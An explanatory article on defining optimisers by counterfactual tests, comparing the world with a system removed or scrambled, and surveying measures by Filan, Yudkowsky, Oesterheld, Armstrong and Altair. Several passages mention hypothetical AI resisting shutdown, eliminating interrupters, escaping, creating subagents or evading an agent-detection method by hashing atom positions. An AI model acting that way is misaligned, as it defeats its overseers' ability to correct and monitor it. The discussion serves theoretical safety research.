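# Defining optimisers by counterfactual tests: removing a system or rearranging its parts

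## What a counterfactual definition of an optimiser says

An optimiser is a system that steers outcomes towards some goal. The term is used mostly in the theory of agents and in AI safety research, where people apply it to chess programs, human beings and natural selection. It has no agreed definition. According to *Defining optimization*, a page of a research wiki on the subject, people tend to feel that they "know it when they see it" but have found optimisation hard to define exactly. One family of proposed definitions is counterfactual. On these definitions, a system is an optimiser if some goal is achieved much better in the actual world than in a world where the system is absent or behaves in some arbitrary way.

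A Go player imagines what would happen if she played different moves, and picks the ones that make a win more likely. Almost everyone would agree that she is steering the game. A thermostat doesn't compare possible actions in this way. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) describes such devices as a negative feedback loop: a sensor, an actuator (here a switch that works the heating) and a policy of correcting the temperature whenever the reading is off. The thermostat brings the room back to 20 degrees after someone has left a window open, which looks at least a little like steering. A bottle cap has no sensor and no moving parts. Water stays in the bottle far more reliably with the cap on than with it off, yet most people would say that the cap's designer did the steering, not the cap.

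In these cases, the outcome alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimiser. People might want a won game, a warm room or a full bottle, but they might also want a dry afternoon, which can happen without any system aiming at it. A definition has to connect the system with the outcome, and a counterfactual definition does this through the difference the system makes to that outcome.

### Solving a problem and steering the surroundings

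"Optimiser" also has a different meaning in computing, and the two are easy to confuse. Joar Skalse's *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019) distinguishes programs that solve an optimisation problem from systems that push their environment in a certain direction. A linear program solver, which finds the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints, is an example of the first kind, and a human being is an example of the second.

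Neither property brings the other with it. If someone connects a linear program solver to the controls of a simulated world, there is no reason to expect its outputs to push that world anywhere in particular, unless the connection is a very clever one. In the other direction Skalse offers a simple tabular reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error and keeps its lessons in a table. Such an agent eventually pushes its environment in a consistent direction, though on Skalse's account it runs no optimisation algorithm inside. (One might quibble that picking the highest entry in a row of a table is already a search, if a tiny one.)

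Arguments can go wrong when they move from describing a system that solves problems to describing one that steers the world. Skalse's example comes from *Superintelligence*, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines software that searches so resourcefully for an answer that it finds a plan to acquire more computing power and get rid of anyone who might interrupt it. Skalse finds no explanation of how a strong solver becomes a system that acts on the world. One commenter on the post suggested that training could explain the change, because a training procedure can modify a program from outside, producing a mere solver early on and a steering system later.

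Other commenters doubted that the distinction holds. A computer is a physical object, they argued, so a running solver rearranges matter and may just be an optimiser whose target lies inside the computer. Skalse had anticipated this objection by comparing a machine that solves very large linear programs very quickly with one that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The two are plainly different, and power doesn't explain the difference, since the first machine may be the better solver. Another participant added that every computer changes its surroundings by running, but steers them only if it systematically brings about a certain state of them. This reply seems right, and the counterfactual definitions are meant to capture steering in this sense.

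Demski draws a related distinction, between selection and control, which helps explain why a definition of an optimiser might use counterfactuals. A selection process, such as the search algorithm simulated annealing, generates and scores a series of candidate solutions, then outputs one. Its range of possibilities is explicit, so an observer can compare the output with a candidate drawn at random. A controller, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, follows only one path. Judging how well it did requires saying what else could have happened, and Demski notes that it is much less clear in this case what the un-optimised baseline should be. The Go player and the thermostat present the same problem, because each game and each winter's day happens only once.

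### The template and its parts

A counterfactual is a conditional statement about a hypothetical possibility, usually one that did not come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of Suzy, who shatters a window with a rock while Billy ties his shoes. The window would not have shattered if Suzy had not thrown the rock, but it would still have shattered if Billy had not tied his shoes. Much of the work on causation starts from a simple analysis in which one event causes another if and only if the second would not have occurred without the first, though philosophers now generally agree that this analysis needs refinement.

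Definitions of optimisers can follow the same pattern. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, the AI researcher Daniel Filan gives the general form, which he goes on to criticise. Under this definition, a system S optimises for a goal G if and only if G has a higher value than it would if S did not exist or had been randomly scrambled. When he first wrote about the idea, in 2018, he treated optimisation as a matter of degree, saying that S optimises for G to the extent that G is much higher than it would be if S did not exist or were doing some other random thing. He classed Eliezer Yudkowsky's and Caspar Oesterheld's definitions as versions of this idea.

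In symbols the comparison is a subtraction:

D = G(actual world) − G(baseline world)

If the baseline involves chance, G(baseline world) is an average over the ways things might have gone. Suppose a Go player beats a certain opponent in 70 games out of 100, and random legal moves would beat him in none. Then D is 0.7 if G is her side's chance of winning, and −0.7 if G is her side's chance of losing. So the test can only show that something optimises for a particular goal, not that it is an optimiser regardless of goal. Anyone who applies the test has to specify the system, the goal, the baseline, and how large a difference is large enough.

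To apply the definition, we have to specify the system's boundary. "The thermostat" may mean the box on the wall, or the box together with the boiler and the wiring. If we remove only the box, the boiler can still run if something else closes the circuit, but if we remove everything, the house has no heating. D may differ between these two counterfactuals.

A goal here is a ranking or numerical scoring of outcomes, which nobody needs to have in mind. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better without specifying how much better one is than another. An ordering is enough to tell whether the actual outcome is better than the baseline outcome, but subtracting the baseline's score from the actual outcome's score requires numbers.

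The template also needs some limit on goals, because a sufficiently contrived goal fits anything. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) illustrates this with bricks and bottle caps. If a goal scores the world 1 when a brick does exactly what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise, the brick achieves the highest possible score, but knowing this is neither interesting nor useful. The template does not rule this out, since a world without the brick scores 0 and D is as large as it can be. *Defining optimization* treats such trivial targets as something a good definition should clarify, not as a serious threat. Still, requiring goals to be simple, or of independent interest, adds a condition to the template.

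The choice of goal also determines whether a mere solver counts as an optimiser. Let G be 1 when a certain stretch of computer memory holds the right answer to a linear program. Without the solver, the memory would almost certainly hold something else, so the solver passes the test. To limit the definition to optimisers in the steering sense, one has to pick goals that concern the world outside the machine, and the test doesn't require this.

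The baseline is the alternative situation that the actual one is compared with, and Filan's wording allows two. In the removal test the system does not exist, while in the rearrangement test its parts or behaviour are randomly scrambled. The two tests can give different answers about the same device. On a winter night, a house without a thermostat may have its heating off and cool to 8 degrees, while a scrambled thermostat that switches the boiler on and off at random might keep the house somewhere in the high teens. The real thermostat does better than both, but by very different margins. On a mild May evening, when the room would have been at 20 degrees anyway, the same thermostat may do no better than having no thermostat.

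Even "if S did not exist" can describe several different situations. If the Go player had not existed, her side might have forfeited the game, a clubmate might have taken her place, or nobody might have arranged the game at all. Other counterfactuals raise the same problem. Someone who says that a match would have lit if struck assumes that the match was dry and that there was oxygen in the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that nobody has found an easy, non-circular way to specify which facts such a speaker may hold fixed. The choice depends largely on context. In a discussion of Caesar's brutality, we might say that he would have used the atom bomb had he been in charge during the Korean War, but in a discussion of his choice of weapons, we might say that he would have used catapults.

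Researchers who try to measure optimisation mathematically face the same problem. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) assumes a default probability distribution over outcomes, which represents what one would expect if the agent did nothing or took some default action. A commenter on that post objects that finding the right default is basically the entire problem. Getting a taco in a desert ought to reflect more optimisation than getting one in Berkeley, where it is easy, but working out how much more requires already knowing how likely tacos are in each place.

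The sign of D is fairly robust, but "much higher" requires a scale for the size of D. Utility functions, the usual way of putting numbers on preferences, do not supply one. Doubling every number in a utility function, or adding 5 to each, leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but doubling also doubles D. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore treats any measure that changes under such rescaling as very questionable. One alternative is to replace the subtraction with the probability that the baseline would produce an outcome at least this good. This requires only an ordering of the outcomes, but it depends even more on the baseline.

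Anyone defining optimisers must also choose whether to set a threshold at all. A reply to *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, calls the exact boundary an open research question and describes things as more or less "optimizer-like". Filan's 2018 wording fits that view better than his later "if and only if", though the later wording has the advantage of being easier to refute.

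### Two directions of attack

Under a definition of this kind, passing the test is both sufficient and necessary for being an optimiser. A condition is sufficient if meeting it guarantees the thing in question, and necessary if the thing is impossible without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the example that if Nellie is an elephant, then she has a trunk. Being an elephant is therefore sufficient for having a trunk, and having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant. A full definition gives a condition that is both sufficient and necessary. For example, Cockneys, on the traditional account, are all and only the people born within the sound of Bow Bells. A critic could challenge that definition by finding someone born there who is not a Cockney, or a Cockney born in Leeds.

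The template can be challenged both as a sufficient condition and as a necessary one. A bottle cap makes a large difference to whether the water stays in the bottle, so if it is not an optimiser, making a large difference is not sufficient. Now suppose a Go player has a stronger player waiting unseen to take over if she fails. She is trying to win and is good at it, yet her side would do no worse without her, so making a difference is not necessary either. The graded version faces weaker forms of the same objections, because it gives high scores to some things that do no steering and zero or negative scores to some that steer well.

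Such counterexamples rest on judgements about what counts as an optimiser, and a defender of the definition can always reject those judgements. For example, most attempted definitions count simple physical systems that settle into a stable state as optimisers, and *Defining optimization* tends to accept this, adding that the more interesting optimisers are agents. Someone could likewise accept that bottle caps are optimisers. But the word would then cover a great many uninteresting objects, and calling something an optimiser would no longer give much reason to worry about it.

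Filan wanted a definition in 2018 because he was worried about systems that optimise without their programmers knowing it. In deep reinforcement learning, a training process searches for a controller, a neural network that takes in observations and returns actions, and keeps one that earns high reward. That controller might itself choose actions by how well they score on some other measure, which has so far agreed with the reward. Once deployed, it might bring about unwelcome outcomes. Filan wanted to be able to examine an algorithm and tell, before running it, whether it optimises. For that purpose he rejected the idea that an optimiser is whatever one can predict only by assuming that it pursues a goal, since a person who has the source code can compute the behaviour step by step. The counterfactual template does not suit his purpose either, because applying it requires knowing how things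 turn out with the system in place, and running the system is often the only practical way to learn that. He thought that a better definition would draw on the internal details of the algorithm, just as one can recognise gradient ascent as optimisation because each step improves its objective a little. He later wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had yet produced such a definition.

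## The removal test: the world with and without the system

The removal test takes as its baseline the world without the system S:

R = E[G with S] − E[G without S]

E stands for expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Using an average prevents one lucky outcome from deciding the result of the test. Suppose a program buys its owner one lottery ticket and the ticket wins. The owner is far richer than he would have been without the program, but averaged over all possible draws, the program loses him a little money. R is therefore slightly negative, and the program fails the test for the goal of making him rich.

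"Without S" means the same situation with S removed and everything else unchanged. For a thermostat, the test compares one particular house with and without it. Other buildings that lack thermostats are a poor comparison, because many are barns and summer cottages where nobody minds the cold, and their January temperatures reveal little about what a thermostat does in a family home. Most of the difficulty with the test lies in the requirement that everything else stay the same.

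A version of this comparison appeared on LessWrong around the beginning of 2010, in the discussion under Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*. Dai had described an imaginary agent whose conscious and unconscious parts have different goals, and wondered whose preferences one should extract from it. Mitchell Porter objected that a physical description of the world contains no preferences, so ascribing them is always a matter of interpretation. Another commenter answered that some cases are clear cut and not a matter of opinion. A thermostat's physics, for example, closely matches a function that computes how far the measured state is from a desired one. On this view, one could find a system's preferences by looking at where things tend to go. A third participant objected that the point of having preferences is to make things go differently from how they would go by themselves.

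The defender of the thermostat then revised the criterion. In the new version, an observer draws a boundary around the supposed agent and compares how its environment tends to behave with and without it. If a function that optimises for some preferred state approximates the difference well, the thing inside the boundary is an optimiser. This differs slightly from computing R, because the observer infers the goal from the difference and doesn't have to supply one at the start.

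The reply was that the test still depends on interpretation in two places. The observer chooses the boundary, which the physics does not mark, and also chooses the theory that predicts what would have happened without the agent. Some theories are better than others, but only by a standard the observer already holds. One participant thought that choosing the theory would be like choosing between Aristotle's mechanics and Newton's, where it is easy to see which is better. Another agreed, but didn't think this answered Porter.

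Choosing where the system ends is more troubling than choosing a theory to predict what would happen without it, because better science can improve the theory but can't settle the boundary. For a thermostat, the theory is the ordinary physics of heat flow, which nobody seriously disputes. The theory is less secure for a Go player or a government, because the alternative history depends on what other people would have done, and no theory of that is as secure as Newton's mechanics.

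### Where the system ends

Suppose a room is 20 degrees when its thermostat and boiler both work, and 0 degrees when either is missing. For the goal of a warm room, the thermostat, the boiler, and the pair together each have an R of 20. R therefore can't be divided among the parts of a system, and it doesn't show which part does the steering.

Tools raise a similar problem. A commenter in the 2010 discussion pointed out that a human alone in a forest without tools or clothes will try to achieve different things from one with machinery and a whole technological infrastructure. Removing a woodcutter also removes her axe if the axe counts as part of the system. Otherwise, the axe stays behind for someone else to pick up, and R may shrink.

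Removing a system also removes its other properties, such as its weight and warmth. A sleeping guest gives off roughly 100 watts, so a bedroom is slightly warmer with her than without her. She therefore passes the removal test for warming the room, even though she does nothing anyone would call steering.

### A thermostat and three baselines

An example with invented numbers shows how much the result of the removal test depends on what replaces the removed system. The temperature outside stays at 0 degrees. The heater gives 6 kilowatts when on, and each kilowatt of average heating keeps the house 5 degrees warmer than the air outside. A thermostat set to 20 degrees runs the heater two-thirds of the time, which averages 4 kilowatts, or 96 kilowatt-hours a day. The house stays so close to 20 degrees that we can ignore the deviations.

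Without a thermostat, the family might run the heater by hand, 12 hours on and 12 hours off. The house then swings between 10 and 20 degrees, averages 15, and uses 72 kilowatt-hours a day. If the heater is stuck on, the house settles at 30 degrees and uses 144 kilowatt-hours a day, and if it is stuck off, the house settles at 0 degrees and uses none.

The table gives R for three goals: warmth (the average temperature), steadiness (a small average distance from 20 degrees) and economy (low energy use).

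| Baseline | Warmth, in degrees | Steadiness, in degrees | Economy, in kilowatt-hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thermostat, heater worked by hand | +5 | +5 | −24 |
| Heater stuck on | −10 | +10 | +48 |
| Heater stuck off | +20 | +20 | −96 |

When the goal is warmth, the thermostat passes against the hand-worked heater and the dead one but fails against the heater that never stops. When the goal is economy, the results are reversed. Against a dead heater, the thermostat also passes as an optimiser for using up energy, with an R of 96. Steadiness is the only goal with a positive score against every baseline in the table, and most people would say a thermostat is for keeping the temperature steady.

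A real optimiser can fail the test against some baselines. For example, a heater stuck at 4 kilowatts would also hold this house at exactly 20 degrees, so the thermostat's R for steadiness against that baseline is zero. The stuck heater matches the thermostat only because the weather never changes. If half the days were at −5 degrees and half at 5, the stuck heater would leave the house at 15 degrees on the cold days and 25 on the mild ones. The thermostat would hold 20 throughout by running the heater at an average of 5 kilowatts on the cold days and 3 on the mild ones. R would rise from 0 to 5 without any change to the thermostat, so the result also depends on the range of circumstances that the average covers.

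The result also depends on when the system is removed and when the outcome is measured. The table compares houses whose temperatures have settled, but this house takes 12 hours to lose half its warmth. If someone takes out the thermostat at noon and the heater goes off, the room is still at 18.9 degrees an hour later and falls to 5 degrees by noon the next day. R for warmth is about 1 after an hour and 15 after a day. After a week the family has probably replaced the thermostat, and R is back near zero. Removing a Go player just before the last move of a won game makes little difference because her earlier moves are still on the board, whereas removing her before the game would remove those moves too.

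### Is there a natural way to do nothing?

One can also imagine that a system takes a "null action", meaning that it does nothing in particular, rather than that it does not exist. Critics object that both ideas are poorly defined, and that different choices of null action give different answers. For example, a driver who does nothing on a motorway leaves the road at the next bend, so almost any driver is a superb optimiser for safety by that baseline, but even a careful driver is not if the baseline is a parked car. One proposed definition avoids the null action by cutting the link between the state of the system and the state of its surroundings.

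A defender of the removal test can reply that the baseline depends on why we are asking. A householder deciding whether to buy a thermostat should compare it with working the heater by hand, while an engineer worried about a faulty switch should compare it with a heater stuck on or off. Someone who has built a room-tidying robot wants to know what happens if she leaves it in its box. She can find out by recording what happens in a messy room with the robot, then setting up the same mess and recording what happens without it.

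This reply works well for measurement, but less well for a definition. Two people with different purposes can correctly reach opposite verdicts about the same thermostat, because whether it is an optimiser depends on the alternative it is compared with. Experiments are also not always possible. For example, nobody can rerun the history of life on Earth without natural selection.

A broader objection is that alternatives exist only for people who lack information. An observer who knew everything about the world would be certain that the robot tidies the room, and would seem to have no other outcome to compare. But R does not drop to zero as an observer learns more about the actual world. It rises if she discovers that the robot also cleaned under the bed, and falls if she finds that it missed a spot. And if certainty about what happened made it senseless to consider what would have happened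 otherwise, the objection would apply to every use of counterfactuals, including the everyday judgement that a rock broke a window.

### Oesterheld's comparison with other possible structures

Caspar Oesterheld's approach, which Filan grouped with the counterfactual definitions, leaves no gap to fill. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015), Oesterheld set out to formalise the view that one should satisfy the preferences of everyone who has any. He worked with cellular automata, toy universes made of cells that change state by a fixed rule at each time step. Nothing in such a universe is labelled an agent, so he needed a way to infer goals from a pattern of cells, which he calls a structure.

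His starting point is how one might study a very odd organism. One could put it in various environments and see which quantities go up. But some quantities go up anyway. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, increases in most environments with or without the organism, so its increase is no evidence of what the organism wants. Oesterheld captures this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence:

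P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

Here s is the structure at a given time step, and u is a utility function that scores whole histories of the universe. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would choose to put s in that place. P(u) is the plausibility of the goal before looking at the structure, and is higher for simpler goals. P(s) is the overall probability of the structure. The result, P(u | s), is the degree to which s has the goal u.

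The formula compares a structure with its alternatives through P(s | u), because the probabilities of all the structures that could occupy the same cells must add up to 1. Suppose there are 1,000 of them. If all of them raise entropy equally well, each gets a probability of 1/1,000 under that goal. If only two serve some other goal well, and the rest hardly at all, each of the two gets about 1/2. When the two goals are equally plausible beforehand, the formula favours the second by about 500 to 1 for either of these structures. A contrived goal, such as having exactly this structure in exactly this place, would give the structure a probability of 1, and only the goal's low prior plausibility, P(u), keeps the formula from favouring it.

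This is closer to replacing a system than to removing it, and it yields a different kind of number from R. If the candidate goals are mutually exclusive, a structure's scores over all of them add up to 1, so the scores rank the structure's possible goals but don't measure how much difference the structure makes. Oesterheld expects a meaningless structure to score highly only for "don't care" functions, which assign every history the same value.

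The formula still depends partly on the observer's choices. Oesterheld describes the prior probabilities as ultimately subjective, and P(s | u) depends on what a rational agent would choose, which decision theorists dispute. He also grants that nobody could compute the full formula. His treatment of purpose may matter more for defining an optimiser. He equates "u is the goal of this structure" with "maximising u was the goal of whoever chose this structure". A person who wants to keep water in a bottle would choose a cap, so the formula doesn't distinguish a tool from the optimiser that chose it.

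### Armstrong's search for the most important part

R and Oesterheld's formula both start from a system that someone has already picked out, whereas Stuart Armstrong's *Detecting agents and subagents* (2015) is about how to find one. An agent need not have clearly identifiable sensors, actuators and goals, and a designer could hide one in the movements of the solar system or the traffic of the internet. Armstrong thought a superintelligent AI with a large effect on the world would be easier to detect. For example, if half the sky suddenly shows signs of preparation for space colonisation, there is probably an AI somewhere in it.

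Armstrong proposes taking a slice of space-time around the moment when such an AI starts running. The agent is the part of the slice that would be most valuable to know about or to change. To make "valuable" more exact, he imagines a second agent, A, that only gathers resources. A receives the details of the slice but can pass only a limited amount of information to an active copy of itself. It would almost certainly report the existence of a powerful rival, since nearly any other agent uses up resources that A wants. In another version, A can flip some of the bits that describe the slice, and an observer notes which ones it prefers to flip.

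The same idea can be used to track an agent over time. Importance should be concentrated in the events that lead up to the AI's creation and peak when it starts running or escapes. A sudden drop may mean that the agent has failed or has created a subagent, another agent that carries on its work. If changing the original agent's goal is still very valuable afterwards, the original probably still controls the subagent. The removal test handles subagents poorly, because removing the original agent leaves the subagent running.

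Armstrong acknowledged that the definition doesn't exactly identify agents, though anything it picks out by mistake must also be very important. One commenter called it a definition of powerful things, which seems fair. An asteroid on course for Earth would be well worth knowing about and a thermostat would not, even though the thermostat is the better candidate for an optimiser. The definition also measures a system against A's goal of gathering resources, not the system's own goal.

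An AI might try to defeat the method by making everything important. It could run a hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled number, over the positions of all the atoms in the solar system, and base its behaviour on the result. Every atom would then affect what happens. Armstrong proposes considering the world without the agent, where the atoms' positions no longer have this importance. But that requires a candidate to remove, so an observer who doesn't yet know where the agent is would have to try different boundaries and compare the results.

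## The rearrangement test: comparison with a random scramble

The rearrangement test doesn't leave a gap where the system was. It compares the actual world with one where the same material, or the same player, is still present but in random order:

X = E[G with S] − E[G with S scrambled]

The second average covers many possible scrambles. We have to decide what to scramble and how likely each scramble is, but we don't have to guess whether a clubmate would have replaced the Go player, because her rearranged parts are still at the table.

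### Scrambling parts, behaviour or outcomes

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines someone rearranging a player's parts, whereas in his 2018 wording he randomises what the system does. Yudkowsky's measure randomises the outcome itself. These three comparisons are very different for a Go player.

If we rearrange the Go player's atoms, we get a heap of matter that makes no moves, and her side loses when the clock runs out. If we randomise her behaviour, she still places stones on permitted points but loses to any competent opponent. If we randomise the outcome, we fill the board's 361 points at random with black stones, white stones and gaps, without anyone playing. Leaving aside ties and the bonus points White gets for moving second, each side is then ahead half the time.

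The table shows X for the goal of winning, using invented win rates.

| Opponent | Her actual win rate | Atoms scrambled | Random legal moves | Random final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone moving at random | 1.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Club player | 0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Champion | 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 |

When the player faces the champion, comparing the result with random final positions makes her look like an optimiser for losing. Random positions take no account of the opponent, so she scores worse for having a harder game. The other two baselines keep the opponent in place.

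Scrambling a system also requires choosing how small the parts are. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) uses the example of a Toyota Corolla, which has roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms would be a vehicle of any kind. But scrambling only the components of the air conditioner would nearly always leave a recognisable car without working air conditioning. Scrambling atoms is so destructive that almost any useful solid object passes the test. Scrambling larger components is more informative because it can show which arrangement matters for which goal.

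Randomising behaviour changes the least. The sleeping guest who passed the removal test by warming the bedroom would warm it about as much if she tossed and turned at random, so her X for warmth is close to zero. This seems an improvement over the removal test, but it requires a list of what the system could have done, which can be hard to draw up. Suppose we list every pattern of signals that a person's brain could send. If nerve damage in her arm has paralysed it, no pattern on the list raises the arm, so she loses no credit for keeping it still. If the damage is in her brain, the list may still include the signals that would have raised the arm, so she seems to be choosing badly. Her score then depends on where the injury is, which has nothing to do with how well she steers.

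### Yudkowsky's optimisation power

Yudkowsky's measure starts with a set of possible outcomes and a ranking of them. We count the outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one, and divide by the total number of outcomes. Optimisation power is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

OP(x) = −log₂(number of outcomes at least as good as x ÷ number of all outcomes)

Suppose a box has 13 switches, each either up or down. Of the 8,192 possible settings, all equally likely, 8 open the lid. Opening the box therefore means reaching one of the best 1 in 1,024 outcomes, which is 10 bits of optimisation power. Each further bit halves that fraction, so 20 bits corresponds to about one in a million.

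The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky remarks that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. A one-in-a-trillion result scores only about 40 bits. Logarithms also let us add scores for independent tasks. A one-in-four result on one task (2 bits) and a one-in-eight result on another (3 bits) combine to make a one-in-32 result (5 bits).

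In *Introduction to optimization* (2023), Alex Altair ranks the eight equally likely results of tossing three coins by their number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits, and two heads score 1 bit because half of all results have at least two heads. One head scores about 0.2 bits and no heads scores zero. The score is never negative, so unlike X it cannot show that a system made things worse. With many equally likely outcomes and no ties, a random outcome scores about 1.4 bits on average, so a score of one or two bits is no sign of an optimiser.

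This measure randomises the outcome rather than the optimiser's parts. Filan can still class it as counterfactual because Yudkowsky interprets the probabilities as how likely the event would be "in the absence of optimization". On that reading, the set of possibilities represents a world without the optimiser, so the measure follows the general template but uses a probability instead of the subtraction.

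Counting states doesn't always show what would have happened without the designers. If nobody had designed the Corolla, its iron would probably still be in the ground as ore, not in a random arrangement of 10²⁹ atoms. The count instead measures how special a car is among arrangements of matter.

Yudkowsky also suggests ranking all possible plans by expected utility and measuring what share are at least as good as the chosen one. This variant resembles randomising the player's behaviour, and it deals with luck much better. If a lottery has 14 million equally likely tickets and one prize, the winner's outcome scores almost 24 bits, but her plan of buying a ticket scores badly on any sensible ranking by expected money. The variant needs utilities as well as a ranking of outcomes, because one plan may offer a good chance of a modest gain and another a slim chance of a large one.

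Yudkowsky also wanted the measure to serve as evidence: an outcome that would be very improbable without an optimiser suggests that there was one. (He adds a message-length condition for when it is worth describing something as an optimiser.) One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the score uses the wrong probability. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. To judge the evidence, we must compare how probable this particular outcome is with an optimiser and without one. This objection is correct, but it affects only the score's use as evidence, and the score still measures how high the outcome ranks.

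### Which possibilities are equally likely?

Counting was easy with the switches on the box, but few real cases come with a list of equally likely outcomes. Suppose a robot mower is meant to end the day as close as possible to its charging station, which is in the middle of a round lawn with a radius of 10 metres. It stops 1 metre from the station. How many bits of optimisation is that?

If the mower is equally likely to be dropped anywhere on the lawn, it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of landing within 1 metre of the station, because that circle covers a hundredth of the lawn. Its score is then 6.6 bits. If it instead sets off from the station in a random direction and stops after a random distance of up to 10 metres, the chance is one in ten and the score is 3.3 bits. Both comparisons are reasonable, but another machine with a score of 5 bits would count as a weaker optimiser than the mower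 on the first and a stronger one on the second.

Altair describes the same difficulty with a rocket that carries samples from another planet back to Earth. An observer could treat every location in the region of space containing both planets as equally likely. Or she could consider only outcomes in which the fuel releases the right amount of energy, or only orbits that pass through the launch site. The more she assumes about the rocket, the less surprising its arrival is, and the fewer bits of optimisation she measures. *Introduction to optimization* accepts that there is not always one objective way to measure optimisation, since the result depends on what one chooses to compare against.

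The set of possibilities can also grow without the task becoming any harder. Suppose a program has to print the smallest non-negative whole number it can, and it prints 0. If the printer can show any number of up to ten digits, the program scores 33 bits, since 0 is the best of 10¹⁰ outcomes. With a twenty-digit printer, the same program scores 66 bits for the same output, only because there are more ways it could have done worse.

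An observer's own expectations usually include the optimiser's influence, so using them as the baseline does not avoid these choices. A taxi passenger may not know which way the driver will turn at each corner, yet be confident of reaching the station. If she used that confidence as the baseline, the driver would get hardly any credit for getting her there. She needs to imagine the taxi turning at random, setting aside the driver's skill but keeping what she knows about the streets and traffic. To do that, she must already know which part of her picture of the world is the driver. The measure is therefore better for assessing an optimiser that someone has already found than for finding one.

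People tend to choose a more demanding baseline than random noise without noticing. Yudkowsky points out that we give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to us, even if a chimpanzee could never have found it, because we compare it with what we could do without effort rather than with random noise, which would do far worse. He thinks this partly explains why people in 2008 said there had been no progress in AI. Compared with random noise, the programs of the day achieved a great deal.

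### Armstrong's objections

In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong questioned whether the measure was rigorous, asking what exactly "a million random tries" meant. He also objected that it shows how hard a solution is to find by chance, but not how good it is. An AI might find a solution ten thousand bits rarer than the best human one but only very slightly better, and Armstrong didn't think we should fear such an AI.

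A commenter replied that this comes from the problem, not from a fault in the measure. Suppose a solution's value is its chance of success, and half of all solutions succeed at least 99 per cent of the time. One bit of optimisation is enough to reach 99 per cent, and another hundred bits can add at most one percentage point, so even an extremely capable AI has very little to gain. This is a good defence of the number as a measure of rarity, but it doesn't address Armstrong's concern, which was how much a system will change the world.

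Rarity is also a poor guide to ability. One commenter compared finding the number that gives a certain total when added to another number with choosing "true" or "false" for each variable in a long logical formula so that the formula is true. The first task is trivial, while nobody knows a method that solves every case of the second quickly. Yet one can set up the two tasks so that a random guess has the same chance of success in each. A pocket calculator that solved the first would then score the same number of bits as a new algorithm that solved the second.

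Another participant objected that exhaustive search, which tries every possibility in turn, would always get the maximum score. The reply was that the measure depends on the outcome a system actually achieves, so a search that needs a century will probably achieve nothing if someone is going to smash the computer in a year. Yudkowsky treats efficiency separately, and in *Optimization* he proposes measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. Natural selection does badly on that measure despite producing butterflies, because it uses so much time and material.

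If the test scores actual outcomes, a foolish king can, oddly, outscore a brilliant peasant. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* similarly asked how optimization power differs from wealth and power, which also help people reach unlikely goals. This may be acceptable for a test of steering, since the king does steer more. But the score doesn't show how much of that steering is due to the king himself and how much to his army.

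### Altair's counterfactual optimisation

Some systems move towards better outcomes by default, so a high final score may owe little to the system under study. Altair offers a way to subtract the default movement. For any state x, let pₓ be the probability of a state that ranks at least as high as x. The optimisation that occurs as a system goes from x to y is the difference between their scores in bits:

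Ω(y | x) = log₂(pₓ ÷ p_y)

Now let fᵗ(x) be the state that x turns into after time t, and let X be a set of starting states. *The optimization toolbox*, another of Altair's drafts from 2023, defines the counterfactual optimisation of a trajectory as its own gain minus the average gain over that set:

Ω_cf(x, t) = Ω(fᵗ(x) | x) − average of Ω(fᵗ(x′) | x′) over all x′ in X

For the house with the thermostat, suppose all temperatures from 0 to 30 degrees are equally likely, and we rank them by how close they are to 20. The house starts at 10 degrees, and two-thirds of the possible temperatures are at least that close to 20. A week later it is half a degree from 20, and only a thirtieth of them are at least that close. The gain is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

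In this example, X consists of four houses at 10 degrees that differ only in their thermostat wiring. One is the original house. The other three are wired incorrectly, so the heater never comes on and the temperature falls to 0, a loss of 0.6 bits for each house. The average gain across the four houses is 0.6 bits. The correctly wired house gains about 3.7 bits more than this average, which is its counterfactual optimisation.

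The formula's scores depend on the choice of X. If all four houses had working thermostats and started at different temperatures, they would all end up at about 20 degrees. The formula would give a positive score to those that started unusually far from 20 and a negative score to those that started close to it. The scores over X always average zero, because each is a difference from the average. Altair suggests using all possible starting conditions or a sample of them. The formula works as a rearrangement test only if X includes enough states in which the optimiser's parts are in a different order.

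*The optimization toolbox* also uses rearrangement to locate an optimiser. The setting is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Some patterns, known as glider guns, keep producing small moving patterns called gliders. Altair proposes flipping each cell of the starting grid in turn, running the game for 1,000 steps, and counting the gliders. If flipping certain cells ruins the result, we can reasonably say that the optimiser is located in those cells. He expects most flips to either leave the count unchanged or reduce it to almost nothing.

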